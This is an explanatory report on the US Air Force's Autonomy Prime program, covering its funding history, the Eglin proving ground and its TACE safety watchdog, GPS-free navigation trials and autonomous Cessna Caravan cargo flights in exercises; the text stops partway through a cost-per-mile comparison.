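# Autonomy Prime: the US Air Force program for self-flying aircraft

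## What Autonomy Prime is and how it grew out of Agility Prime

Autonomy Prime is a US Air Force program that helps commercial companies test technology for self-flying aircraft and tries to get the military to adopt what works. AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force, runs the program. AFWERX is part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and mostly funds small companies and start-ups. The program serves the military offices that buy aircraft and the units that would use them. Its commercial partners range from makers of small drones to two firms that modified the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, to fly itself. Most public information about the program comes from the Air Force or from companies with Air Force contracts, so claims of success deserve some skepticism.

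### Who is flying, and why the Air Force cares

An aircraft flies autonomously when software, rather than a person, makes the moment-to-moment decisions and moves the controls. Clouse (2024), in *AFWERX launches new Prime program*, describes such a system built by Xwing, a start-up that Joby Aviation later acquired. With it, an aircraft can taxi, take off, reach a destination, avoid hazards and land "without any human input". This doesn't mean that nobody is on board, and test flights may well carry a safety pilot who monitors the system and can take over.

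Uncrewed flight means that nobody is on board, even if someone on the ground steers the aircraft by joystick and it is hardly autonomous. An autonomous aircraft can still have a crew, such as a self-flying Caravan with a safety pilot in the cockpit. In remotely supervised flight, a person at a ground control station watches the aircraft and can change its mission, such as by sending it to a different airfield, but does not steer it by hand. Reduced-crew flight still has people in the cockpit, but fewer than the designers planned for, and software does part of the missing pilot's work.

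The military case for this work rests largely on a concept called Agile Combat Employment. A fighter wing at one big base gives an enemy with long-range missiles one big target, so the Air Force wants to be able to spread its aircraft over many small airfields and keep moving them. This makes it harder to supply parts. If a jet at the home base needs a new pump, a mechanic can fetch one from the warehouse, but if the wing is split among six airstrips, someone may have to fly the pump in. A C-130, a four-engine transport with a full crew, is an expensive way to deliver one box, and dozens of jets will need many such deliveries. A small cargo aircraft that needs no pilot looks attractive for this job. AFWERX's *FY2024 Annual Report* (2025) argues that autonomous deliveries could shorten maintenance delays and free larger transports for more critical work, but it gives no measured saving.

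### The parent program

Autonomy Prime was modeled on Agility Prime, AFWERX's program for electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), the small battery-powered aircraft that several companies hope to sell as air taxis. AFWERX dates Agility Prime to 2019, and it launched publicly in spring 2020. According to Defense Daily's *Air Force Announces Virtual Kickoff for Agility Prime’s ‘Air Race to Certification’*, the plan was to use private investment in these aircraft for military purposes and to offer military resources such as wind tunnels and test ranges in return.

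In an ordinary acquisition program, the government states what it wants and pays a company to build it. In a Prime program, Federal Times explained in 2022, AFWERX asks companies what they are already working on and how the military could adapt it. The companies bring technology they are developing for civil markets, and the Air Force contributes more than money. AFWERX's *Prime* page lists test infrastructure, certification authorities (the people who judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly), relationships with other agencies and early operational uses. Lt. Col. Tom Meagher, who then headed the Prime division, expected some firms to charge nothing in return for test access.

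AFWERX says Agility Prime awarded more than 60 contracts worth over $390 million and "contributed to" more than $14 billion of private investment. The investment is much harder to credit to the program, since investors were already interested in air taxis. But the military did get to use the aircraft. In February 2024, an electric aircraft from BETA Technologies flew 16 sorties in five days during a Vermont Air National Guard exercise, carrying supplies and simulated casualties.

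Agility Prime lacked a buyer. The Air Current reported that Will Roper, the acquisition chief behind the program, had wanted the US to dominate the eVTOL industry as a way of competing with China, but that the Air Force under Secretary Frank Kendall had lost much of its interest in that goal by October 2022. AFWERX gradually shifted its attention to hybrid-electric aircraft, which are expected to offer more range and payload than those powered by batteries alone. In early 2025, a spokesperson confirmed that Agility Prime was becoming Agile Support Prime.

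In June 2025, the Air Force planned to request a wind-down of Agility Prime for fiscal 2026, the year beginning in October 2025, according to Aviation Today's *AFWERX Agility Prime to Take Hit in FY 2026 Budget* (2025). Gen. Dave Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, told a House committee that with limited money the service was favoring projects that had a "transition partner", an office ready to take over the technology and pay for it. Rep. Chrissy Houlahan objected that ideas that once sounded far-fetched, such as text messaging, sometimes succeed. Allvin agreed but did not offer funding. He also said that a new Integrated Capabilities Command would be better able to judge the value of such ideas.

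The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), the official table of research budgets, shows that funding for AFWERX's own budget line fell from $97.3 million in fiscal 2024 to $62.6 million in 2025. The request for 2026 was $18.5 million.

Congress provided $50.6 billion for Air Force research, less than the $52.0 billion requested, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanation that accompanies the final bill. That total does not show how much AFWERX received, or whether any of it went to Agility Prime. According to the same document, Air Force headquarters was expected to absorb Allvin's new command by April 2026, which undercuts the idea that the command would take on orphaned technology.

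### From request to solicitation

Autonomy Prime began while Agility Prime was losing favor. AFWERX published a request for information on 9 September 2022, and Milligan (2022), in *AFWERX releases Autonomy Prime RFI*, reports that the new program would follow Agility Prime's philosophy of sharing with industry the work of reducing risk. AFWERX asked for ways to improve a test site, such as testbed aircraft and simulations, and for autonomy technologies to test there, such as sensors, communications and algorithms. The timing probably helped, because several of Kendall's priorities depended on autonomy, including the drones meant to fly alongside fighters. Autonomy therefore had support at the top of the service when electric air taxis were losing it.

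Meagher hoped to send out solicitations in early 2023 and have technology in hand that year, but it took longer. Lt. Col. Bryan Ralston, who became the program's branch chief, and his team wrote a strategy and pitched it to their superiors, a process Ralston compared to a start-up courting investors. Andrew Hunter, the assistant secretary of the Air Force for acquisition, approved the program in April 2023. The first company tested at the program's Florida proving ground that October, and the formal solicitation opened on 30 January 2024.

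That solicitation is an "Innovative Capabilities Opening", under which AFWERX issues separate calls that it named "fly-offs". In each one, companies compete for prototype work on one narrow problem. The first sought ways for small drones to navigate by alternative means such as landmarks, magnetism or the sun, according to AFWERX's *Fly-Off #1 Opportunity Open for Submissions*. The call drew more than 50 proposals and closed on 1 August 2024.

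### How a company gets from a study to a sale

The program's best-known partners entered through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) rather than the umbrella solicitation. SBIR is a federal program that AFWERX administers for the Air Force, and it has far more money than any Prime program. SBIR has three phases, and AFWERX gave the limits below for fiscal 2024.

Phase I pays for a feasibility study. A company with its own idea can get up to $75,000 for three months, while one answering a problem the Air Force has specified can get up to $180,000 for six. Phase II pays for a prototype over roughly two years, with up to $1.25 million for a company's own idea or $1.8 million for a specified problem. By Phase II, a company proposing its own idea must have a signed memorandum from an Air Force customer. A company that already has one may skip Phase I.

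Many firms stall at this point because they have a working prototype but no office has budgeted to buy it. AFWERX offers two kinds of bridging award, one of $375,000 to $2 million and one of $3 million to $15 million, and combines them with matching money from government customers or private investors. In Phase III, a government customer signs a contract to continue or extend the earlier work and pays for it with non-SBIR funds.

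AFWERX overstates the case when it calls Phase III a clear sign that a technology has moved past prototypes into real use. Xwing won a Phase II contract for flight trials in March 2023 and a Phase III contract in December 2023, but the Phase III contract paid for a useful follow-on demonstration "in an operationally relevant environment", and nobody had bought an aircraft. The first contract came a month before Hunter approved Autonomy Prime and the second a month before the solicitation opened, so the program was at first partly a new label for work that SBIR had already started.

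Contract values can be just as misleading. AFWERX reports that Rise8, a software firm in Tampa, went from a Phase I award in November 2022 to a Phase III contract with Autonomy Prime in 2023. Smith (2025) describes an August 2025 modification as Autonomy Prime work and puts the total contract at $499 million, with completion in June 2030. That total is about 27 times the entire AFWERX budget line requested for fiscal 2026, but it is a ceiling on future orders. The Air Force committed no funds at the time of award, according to the award notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Rise8's Mission Scales Up* (2025).

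The official budget table has no line for Autonomy Prime. Meagher declined to give its cost in 2022, saying only that the program operated within Agility Prime's budget and that individual efforts would cost between thousands of dollars and the low millions. HigherGov's *AFWERX* page, a commercial summary of the budget documents, lists both programs among those that Congress has funded through "adds", money that legislators insert on top of what the Air Force requests. A request normally leaves out such additions, so part of the apparent drop from $62.6 million to $18.5 million comes from comparing a budget with adds to one without. Funding through adds also means that the program's money depends on support in Congress each year.

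### A change of emphasis

AFWERX's *Autonomy Prime* page listed four lines of effort in December 2024. It had the same text in November 2025 but a different list by January 2026.

| December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Autonomy Proving Grounds:** technology scouting, low-cost drone test beds, shared computing and data | **Autonomy Proving Grounds:** the same, plus a digital test environment |
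| **Multi-Vehicle Control Interface:** interfaces for human operators, a government-owned architecture for apps | **Robotics Software Architecture:** teaming between machines, sensing and positioning, robot-to-robot communication |
| **Autonomous Air Operations:** remotely supervised cargo aircraft, rapid autonomy kits, help with regulations and certification standards | **Strategic Operations:** swarming drones, a "Long-Range Kill Web", attritable intelligence, rapid autonomy kits, distributed sensors |
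| **Enabling Technologies:** detect and avoid, simulation, run-time assurance, alternative navigation | **Enabling Technologies:** alternative navigation, computer vision, collaborative autonomy, sensor fusion, cheap off-the-shelf parts |

Combat drones had replaced the cargo aircraft on the list. A kill web is a network that lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons, and "attritable" is a military term for cheap enough to lose. The change in the last row may matter more. Detect and avoid does the pilot's job of noticing other aircraft and keeping clear of them. Run-time assurance is software that monitors an autonomous system and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. Both matter much more for getting permission to fly a self-flying cargo plane through ordinary airspace than for building disposable drones for a war zone. Together with the loss of the work on certification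 standards, that change looks like a shift away from aircraft that share the sky with airliners.

The shift also started earlier than the web page suggests. AFWERX's report on fiscal 2024 presented the cargo flights as a success, but it already described the program's focus as small drones and alternative navigation.

Still, a web page is weak evidence about spending, and this one lists no contract or sum for the kill web. The autonomy kits remained under a new heading, and the January 2026 page still included an invitation for companies to help shape "the future of Air Force logistics". Cargo aircraft could also have left the list because another office had taken over the work, which is the goal of a Prime program.

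### Is it still running?

According to a banner on the January 2026 page, AFWERX had paused new activity because Congress had let the authorization for SBIR expire on 1 October 2025. Existing awards remained valid, but new companies could not join Autonomy Prime through SBIR, as Xwing and Rise8 had.

The SBIR/STTR program reopened in spring 2026. Clouse (2026), in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, reports that a new law extended it through fiscal 2031. The first new round was due to open on 6 May, according to an AFWERX (2026) briefing, and its topics included drones that fly in formation behind a leader and "Intelligent Threat Aware Autonomy". AFWERX planned to group companies into cohorts around seven priorities, including small drones, drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft, and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). These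 priorities covered most of Autonomy Prime's subject matter, though the program's name did not appear in the announcement.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was reorganizing at the same time, and AFWERX became part of a new Technology Transition Office. AFRL's announcement, *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026), calls the reorganization the lab's biggest organizational change in nearly 30 years. It doesn't mention the Prime programs either.

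Other evidence is mixed. The umbrella solicitation was in use as late as April 2026, but according to G2Xchange's *AFWERX Prime Innovative Capabilities Opening* page, the new call was for electric fixed-wing aircraft, for which Congress had added money in fiscal 2025. In November 2026, AFWERX's *About Us* page featured a success story about Darkhive, a drone-software company that had won a Phase III contract in 2023, but the story did not mention Autonomy Prime. In July 2026, the newest item under the "autonomy prime" tag at Air Force Materiel Command, AFRL's parent organization, was from February 2024, but this is weak evidence because the tag may not have been kept up to date.

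None of this shows whether the Air Force still runs a program called Autonomy Prime. AFWERX announced the closure of a sister program, Integration Prime, which dealt with command networks, at the end of fiscal 2024. Another, Agility Prime, ended more quietly, changing its name and then dropping out of the budget plans. In late 2026, contracts and research topics probably continue under AFWERX's new priorities, whether or not the Air Force still uses the Autonomy Prime name.

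## The Florida proving ground and the small-drone work

Autonomy Prime produced a test site, the Autonomy, Data and AI Experimentation (ADAx) proving ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 96th Test Wing leads it for AFWERX and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Specialists from across the base met in February 2023 to start work on its test programs, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort*. Some of its projects are large, such as turning F-16 fighters into test beds for autonomy. Autonomy Prime's part is a small-drone operation called the Autonomy Prime Environment for Experimentation (APEX), which flies from Duke Field, ten miles north of the main base. The drones have no safety pilot aboard, but operators monitor them from the ground.

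### Why a bug fix can mean a new approval

Before a military test flight, reviewers have to agree that it is safe to test a particular aircraft running particular software. Fixing a bug may take an hour, but it changes the software they approved, so the developer may have to go back to them before flying again. Clouse reports that Ralston, Autonomy Prime's branch chief, wanted to stop repeating the approval process for every bug in an algorithm.

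Autonomy makes the reviewers' job harder. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico et al., 2018) explains that testers can't script the behavior of an aircraft that chooses its own course. A bad choice could take the aircraft over a populated area.

Duke Field lies inside restricted airspace, which removes some of the danger by keeping most other traffic away. Safety software reduces much of the remaining risk by overriding the program under test when it does something dangerous. If reviewers trust that software to keep the drone within safe limits, they have less reason to re-examine the company's program after each change. This presumably makes quick corrections possible, although neither AFWERX nor Eglin has explained the approval rules in detail.

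### The watchdog

The overruling software is part of a system called TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed TACE over ten years for several government sponsors. It sits between the company's program, which decides where to go, and the autopilot, the simpler software that holds a course and moves the controls. TACE normally lets the program's commands through to the autopilot.

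Before the flight, the test director sets limits and chooses a response to each violation. In tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California, Lutz and colleagues required the drone to stay inside its permitted area and out of no-go zones, keep a set distance from other aircraft, keep its radio link, and stay within physical limits such as a maximum bank angle. When a drone breaks a limit, a component called the watchdog cuts off the company's program and commands the autopilot itself, for example to fly to a safe point and circle there. The test director then decides whether to resume. A person on the ground can also steer the drone directly. At Edwards, the watchdog ran on a separate processor so that a crash in the autonomy software would not disable it.

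The rules can be quite simple. Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, give an example for a rectangular range. Let (x, y) be the drone's position measured from the center, and let X and Y be the distances from the center to the edges. The drone has left the range if

|x| ≥ X or |y| ≥ Y.

It is too close to another aircraft at (a, b) if

(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ d²,

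where d is the minimum safe distance. The watchdog checks these conditions about once a second. If the drone is out of bounds, the watchdog switches off the autonomy and switches on a path planner that flies back toward the center. Once the drone is inside, the watchdog switches the planner off and the autonomy back on. If another aircraft gets too close on the way back, the watchdog can deal with that first. This was an experimental design, and the version at Eglin may work differently.

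A watchdog can also fail, because people configure it for each test, and Lowman and Van Besien expected occasional, possibly dangerous mistakes. In one early simulation, the drone entered a situation that matched none of the states in the watchdog's model and was left adrift in the air. The two proposed using automated proofs to check, before a flight, that every configuration always has at least one valid state and a route to a safe one.

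TACE can also feed the drone simulated surroundings, so a developer can test it against many simulated aircraft without risking a real collision. In one Edwards test, two small drones searched for a ground vehicle that existed only in software. One found it and signaled the other to join it. When the second drone came too close to the first, the watchdog sent them to separate holding points.

### Flights at Duke Field

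Most of the public information about the flights comes from Samuel King Jr., who writes for the Air Force at Eglin. His article *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* reports that the first flight, on 20 July 2023, tested the watchdog itself. Operators launched an Osprey MK III, a 50-pound drone about seven feet long, and handed control to a program that engineers had written to fly out of bounds. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog took over and sent it to a safe point. The team made five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours. This was a sensible place to start, but it tested only one kind of limit on one aircraft.

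The first outside developer, Near Earth Autonomy, brought an eight-foot drone, the Griff 135, to the proving ground on 23–27 October 2023. King reports in *AI, autonomy proving ground hosts first 3rd-party developer* that the company demonstrated over several short flights that the drone could detect objects and land autonomously. He doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or failed. The company mainly wanted to try an arrangement much like the watchdog's, with the complex autonomy on one computer and the safety-critical software on another, which it hoped would make the equipment easier to accredit.

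King also reports that ADAx took a contractor's test plan to flight in as little as six weeks. Clouse says corrections take "hours, not weeks". Both can be true, since a company might wait six weeks for its first flight and then fix bugs the same day. But neither Clouse nor King gives an example of a same-day fix, so fast correction, the site's main selling point, is plausible but undocumented.

Near Earth returned for its third test mission in October 2024, and this time the Griff 135 shared airspace with an Air Force drone, a TRV-150. The Griff located the other drone and maneuvered to avoid it on two successive flights, according to King in *Developer, AF aerial systems conduct flight test together*. Two successes are limited evidence that the system is reliable. If there was one encounter per flight, a system that failed one time in five would still have had a 64% chance of succeeding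 both times.

The TRV-150 was also easy to detect because it was broadcasting its position. Some gliders and old light aircraft have no transmitter, and a military aircraft may switch its transmitter off. To avoid these aircraft, a drone needs cameras, radar or some other way of finding them, which the test didn't cover. The broadcasts also normally rely on GPS, so jamming could make even aircraft that broadcast hard to locate. Near Earth's head of systems engineering called the flights a milestone on the path to full traffic avoidance, which seems about right.

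### The contest for navigation without GPS

The program's first fly-off focused on how small drones can navigate when they lose GPS. GPS signals travel more than 10,000 miles from the satellites and arrive weak, so a jammer can drown them out and a spoofer can replace them with false ones. Defense Daily's *Autonomy Prime Fly-Off to Focus on Alternative Navigation* reported that the contest would take place at Duke Field.

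AFWERX invited companies to use any of five techniques, alone or combined, or to propose something new:

- Visual navigation compares what a camera sees with stored images of the ground. It struggles over open water or in cloud.
- Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up every acceleration since. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts.
- Timing methods work out a position from radio signals, which an enemy may also be able to jam.
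- Magnetic navigation matches small variations in the Earth's magnetic field to a map. The aircraft's own electronics can swamp them.
- Solar and astronomical navigation measures the direction of the sun or stars, and needs a clear view of them.

The Air Force tested magnetic navigation on a large C-17 transport in 2023 and used it as the plane's main method of navigation in flight the following year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How This Tiny Drone Could Help Aircrews Navigate Without GPS*. The device tested in 2023 was the size of a mini fridge. The Osprey weighs only 50 pounds, so entrants had to manage with far less space and power.

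The judges were to score entries on accuracy, system requirements, cost, and how easily the equipment fits into other aircraft, according to Sweetspot's *AFWERX Prime Innovative Capabilities Opening*, an online listing of the solicitation. Lt. Col. Jonathan Gilbert, who by then headed the Prime division, called the setup a "black-box test environment". In black-box testing, testers measure what a system does without looking at how it works inside. Companies can keep their code private, and the Air Force can compare rival products on the same drone, but testers can't tell from a poor score what went wrong.

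On 15 August 2025, a year after the call closed, the Osprey flew with an outside company's software for the first time. King reports in *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight* that it took off under manual control, then flew autonomously at about 1,000 feet, relying on that software for its location. He links the flight to the fly-offs but doesn't name the company, identify the technique it used, or say how accurate its position estimates were.

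No announcement of a winner has been found. AFWERX was still evaluating proposals in December 2024, and by January 2026 its program page no longer mentioned the competition. Companies that take part in a fly-off receive official Air Force test reports, so unpublished results may well exist. The Air Force also pays for the testing, which helps small firms whether or not they win.

King's report doesn't mention any jamming during the August flight. That matters because attack drones designed to work under jamming did badly in a separate trial in Alaska in June 2025, according to Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, ran the trial. A drone from AV, with a navigation system that doesn't need satellites, repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and then hit a hill. One from Dragoon flew past its target,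 crashed and caught fire. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs.

Those drones had a harder job than the Osprey because they had to find and hit a target while jammers attacked their communications as well as their navigation. AV's drone had the kind of equipment the fly-off was meant to find, but that wasn't enough. Lutz and colleagues reported plans to use TACE to simulate GPS jamming and lost communications. This would help, though the simulation would include only the kinds of jamming its programmers had thought of.

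### Safe tests and trusted aircraft

Ralston has said that the program's core mission is to provide an environment that can evaluate and produce "safe and trusted autonomy". Fast iteration helps because developers who can fly every day find more faults than those who wait weeks between flights. On a controlled range, they can also recreate the situation that caused a fault and check that the fault is gone.

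But the watchdog makes the test safe even if the software is terrible, so a drone could try to leave the range ten times in an afternoon and still return undamaged. To judge the software, it would help to know how often the watchdog stepped in and whether that number fell from one version to the next. King's reports don't include these figures for any company's software.

Fixing software quickly can also make it harder to build up evidence about it. If a developer flies 20 versions of a program twice each, only two of the 40 flights use the final version, and the last fix may have broken something that worked before. At some point the developer has to stop changing the program and fly the same version many times, preferably somewhere unfamiliar.

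Lutz and colleagues suggest that a watchdog could also protect aircraft in military service. This might work, but the safe responses would have to change. Circling at a holding point is fine over an empty range, but in busy airspace another aircraft may already be there, and over a battlefield a circling drone is an easy target.

### Darkhive, Rise8 and the larger contracts

A drone that passes its tests still needs a buyer. The Alaska project had none, and Emeneker told Defense News that his team was phoning program offices every day. But Darkhive, a start-up in San Antonio, won a Phase III contract in 2023 to integrate and test autonomy software on several kinds of drone. In March of that year, it had five employees building prototypes of a drone that weighed less than a pound, according to AviationPros' *San Antonio Drone Developer Darkhive Wins $5 Million Air Force Contract* (2023).

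Darkhive (2023) said that its contract was with Autonomy Prime, and Petersen, in *Darkhive, Rise8 & Second Front Systems Receive $95M Modifications*, reports the same, based on a Defense Department notice. So the program sponsored the first contract, although the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center handled the contracting and AFWERX's success story doesn't mention the program.

The $5 million was a ceiling on orders. OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award* lists a total value of $4.95 million and an initial commitment of zero. In December 2023 the Air Force raised the ceiling to $100 million for Darkhive, Rise8 and a third software company, Second Front Systems. According to Defense Daily's *Contract Award Second Front Systems*, the Air Force committed no money to Second Front at the time.

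Darkhive's big order came from the Army. AFWERX (2026) says the company received $49.7 million in 2026 through Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), a Pentagon program that helps companies move from development to production. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Awards First Round Of APFIT Projects Using FY '26 Funds*, it was the program's largest award so far and went to an Army command-and-control project. HigherGov's *FA873023DB003-W15P7T26F0042* (2026) lists a $47.8 million Army order to Darkhive that March, with all the money committed. The record doesn't mention APFIT, but the order's size, date and buyer match the award, so it is probably most of that money.

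The Army placed that order under the contract that Autonomy Prime set up in 2023. The order is a real transition and a better result than most small defense companies get. It is weaker evidence that the proving ground helped, because AFWERX's account of Darkhive doesn't mention Duke Field. Autonomy Prime may have helped mainly by creating a contract that another service could use.

Other drone makers also won contracts. RapidFlight (2024) announced one from Autonomy Prime, worth up to $10 million, for a customizable fixed-wing drone. Firestorm Labs has a closer link to the test site, since AFWERX says the company's December 2024 contract, worth up to $100 million, includes integration into the proving ground. Firestorm's Tempest drone flew with US Marines in the Philippines in April 2026, though by then the company had won several other military awards.

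Rise8, whose work is less directly related to flying, helps government teams release software in small, frequent updates instead of waiting months or years for a big one. AFWERX (2026) lists ten organizations that have placed orders under the firm's contract, which has a $499 million ceiling. They include several Space Force units and the Department of Veterans Affairs. One order continued work on a portal for requesting satellite communications. Most of these customers have little to do with self-flying aircraft, so even their actual spending through the contract is a poor measure of how much the Air Force is investing in autonomy.

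## The self-flying Cessna Caravan, from exercises to a purchase

Outside Florida, Autonomy Prime is best known for cargo flights by two companies that modified Cessna Caravans to fly themselves. One of them, Xwing, first flew its aircraft autonomously in 2020. Clouse (2024) reports in *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* that Xwing had logged more than 500 autonomous hours over 250 flights by January 2024. That June, Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, bought Xwing's autonomy division and its software, Superpilot, so the later flights appear under Joby's name.

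Two former SpaceX employees founded the other company, Reliable Robotics, in 2017, according to Defense Daily's *Reliable Robotics Receives USAF Award to Launch Autonomous Cargo Logistics Program*. It won its SBIR Phase II and Phase III contracts in April and October 2022, so, like Xwing, it was already working for AFWERX when Hunter approved Autonomy Prime.

Both companies started with an ordinary Caravan, a 41-foot-long propeller aircraft that can carry up to 3,000 pounds. Reliable's kit consists of software, computers, wiring and actuators (the motors that move the controls), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Gets Ambitious with Yearlong Test of Autonomous Cargo Craft*. Modifying an existing aircraft is much easier than designing a new one, and many mechanics already know how to maintain a Caravan.

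### From loading to landing

According to Reliable Robotics' *The Autonomous Aviation Solution for the Indo-Pacific Contested Logistics Challenge*, a ground crew prepares and loads the aircraft as it would for any other cargo mission. The onboard system then does all the taxiing and flying while the remote supervisor, whom Reliable calls a remote pilot, monitors it. Another ground crew unloads the cargo at the destination. Reliable says its detect and avoid system prevents collisions in the air and on the ground.

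The supervisor can send a new flight plan during the flight, and the onboard system works out how to move the controls to follow it. This matters for Agile Combat Employment because the destination may come under attack, or another base may need the part more. Bad weather is a more ordinary reason to change course. Joby reports that its aircraft has rerouted around thunderstorms, but doesn't say whether the software or the supervisor chose the detours. If the supervisor has to choose them, one person can't supervise many aircraft at once.

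Landing at an unfamiliar airfield is harder. At large airports, an autopilot can follow radio beams down to the runway, but small airstrips often don't have them. According to Clouse's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (2025), Joby's Caravan uses onboard sensors and external imagery instead. Clouse doesn't explain how they work together, but presumably the imagery shows where the runway should be and the sensors help the aircraft line up on the approach. Reliable says its Caravan will land on unimproved runways and even roads, but the exercise flights Clouse describes used established airfields.

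The public descriptions give too little detail to compare the two designs properly. Joby stresses sensing and imagery, while Reliable stresses backup systems and very dependable navigation. Their business plans differ more clearly. Joby wants to apply what it learns to its air taxis. Reliable wants to sell a retrofit for many kinds of aircraft and has studied one for the KC-135, a large refueling tanker. Reliable offers the Air Force both reduced-crew and crewless versions, according to sUAS News' *Reliable Robotics Selected for U.S. Air Force Funding Program* (2024).

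Reliable has also flown a Caravan with nobody on board. DroneXL (2026) reports that the aircraft flew for 12 minutes from Hollister, California, in November 2023, while a supervisor watched from Mountain View, 50 miles away. Joby's big demonstrations, described below, all had a safety pilot.

### Two exercises in California

The Caravans first took part in an Air Force exercise at Agile Flag 24-1, from 26 January to 1 February 2024. The 4th Fighter Wing, from North Carolina, was practicing keeping its jets flying away from home, using McClellan Airfield in Sacramento as its main base. AFWERX had spent nearly a year arranging the visit and at first promised only that the companies would show up and stay out of the way.

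On the first morning, airmen at McClellan watched a live feed of Xwing's Caravan taking off and landing at a small airport nearby. Air Force leaders then asked whether the Caravan, instead of a larger cargo aircraft, could fetch equipment from March Air Reserve Base, about 400 miles away in Southern California. It returned with the equipment at 8:20 that evening. The load weighed much less than the 1,200 pounds the aircraft can carry over long distances. Still, this was probably the most convincing flight of the exercise, because the Air Force requested it at short notice and Xwing hadn't planned it as a demonstration.

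Xwing flew more than 2,800 miles that week, to military bases and civilian airports around California, according to Clouse (2024), in *AFWERX Autonomy Prime partners demonstrate autonomous flight capabilities*. Reliable's team, which had a smaller part, arrived on 30 January, unloaded a portable control station, and in under 20 minutes was ready to operate a Caravan at Hollister, more than 120 miles away. The airmen watched that flight on a TV screen. Clouse doesn't mention cargo on Reliable's aircraft or give a flight count for either company.

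AFWERX brought both companies back for Agile Flag 24-3, from 5 to 9 August 2024, and this time it took part in the planning conferences. Two wings, one from Georgia and one from Beale Air Force Base in California, had to keep aircraft flying while a simulated enemy made their work harder. The Caravans flew from Mojave Air and Space Port and carried aircraft parts and supplies to and from places such as Edwards Air Force Base, Travis Air Force Base and an airport in Victorville. Clouse (2024) reports in *Autonomous aviation transforms logistics during AGILE FLAG 24-3 exercise* that the two companies made 47 flights covering more than 6,600 miles. That averages about 140 miles per flight.

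Capt. Mackenzie Thompson, whose team maintained jets during the exercise, said the delivery service "saved us a lot of time and manpower". But Clouse, who writes for the lab that oversees AFWERX, doesn't report how much cargo moved, how many deliveries were late or canceled, or how many jets flew sooner because a part arrived. After the first exercise, AFWERX planned to analyze the data and brief Air Force leaders, so the Air Force may have better figures.

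Clouse also doesn't say who was on board in either exercise. Safety pilots seem likely, because Joby still carried one a year later and either company would have had good reason to advertise 47 flights with an empty cockpit.

### Hawaii, and the miles that came from getting there

The next test was in the Pacific, where the Air Force most needs to supply small, distant bases. From 24 to 30 July 2025, Joby took part in Resolute Force Pacific (REFORPAC), an exercise with more than 400 aircraft. Its Caravan flew from Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam to airfields on Hawaii, Lanai, Maui and Oahu, supervised remotely, mainly from Guam, almost 4,000 miles away. A safety pilot was aboard every flight, so the Defense One headline *Air Force debuts pilotless cargo flights in the Pacific* is misleading. According to the Air Force, that pilot never had to touch the controls.

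Joby announced more than 7,000 miles of autonomous operations. *Joby Aviation demonstrates autonomous Superpilot technology in Pacific defense exercise* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) gives a total of 7,342 miles in 43.7 hours. The six exercise sorties covered only 2,416 of those miles. The other 4,925, or about two thirds, came from flying the aircraft to the exercise and back.

The ocean crossing was a serious test of endurance and long-distance supervision, but it provides little evidence about delivering cargo. Each way was probably about 2,500 miles, more than twice the distance a Caravan can fly carrying 1,200 pounds, so the aircraft presumably carried extra fuel where the cargo would normally go. The island flights are closer to what the Air Force wants. They included rapid deliveries, surveillance routes and mid-flight changes of mission, in both busy and uncontrolled airspace.

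REFORPAC was less realistic than the California exercises in one respect, because its cargo missions around the islands were simulated, while the wings at Agile Flag were waiting for real parts. A Pacific Air Forces spokesperson told Defense One that the flights tested autonomy over long distances, on changing routes and in varied weather. The spokesperson didn't mention jamming, which would be an obvious way for an enemy to attack an aircraft supervised from across an ocean.

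Joby's Caravan made an even longer journey in September 2026. *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* (Browning, 2026) reports that the aircraft left Concord, California, on 8 September as part of a month-long publicity tour and had reached the Outer Banks of North Carolina by 16 September. The company calls this the first autonomous flight across the United States, though it was a series of flights with stops that included Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina.

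The route covered 3,199 miles, and the safety pilot made no control inputs, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). Supervisors worked from California and Shaw, up to 2,323 miles from the aircraft. Fitting in with other traffic was probably harder at Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the country's busiest small-aircraft airports, than at a quiet island airfield. Joby also demonstrated military flight operations at Shaw, but it presented the trip as its own tour and didn't mention Autonomy Prime.

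### How much cheaper is it?

Besides speed, the Air Force's main argument for the autonomous Caravan is its low operating cost. Clouse puts it at $1,200 to $1,600 an hour, compared with $7,671 for a C-130J and $20,941 for a C-17, a much larger jet transport. The comparison is fair if the only cargo is a small box, but it gets more complicated when there is more to carry.

Take $1,400 an hour for the Caravan, the middle of the range. A C-130J then costs

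$7,671 ÷ $1,400 ≈ 5.5 times as much per hour.

A Caravan carries 1,200 pounds over a long distance. If the two aircraft flew at the same speed, the C-130J would be cheaper per pound once it carried more than about 6,600 pounds, or 5.5 times the Caravan's load.

But the C-130J is much faster. Joby's REFORPAC figures work out to an average of 168 miles an hour, while a C-130J cruises at roughly 400. The cost per mile is therefore

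- Caravan: $1,400 ÷ 168 ≈ $8.30
- C-130J: $7,671 ÷ 400 ≈ $19.20

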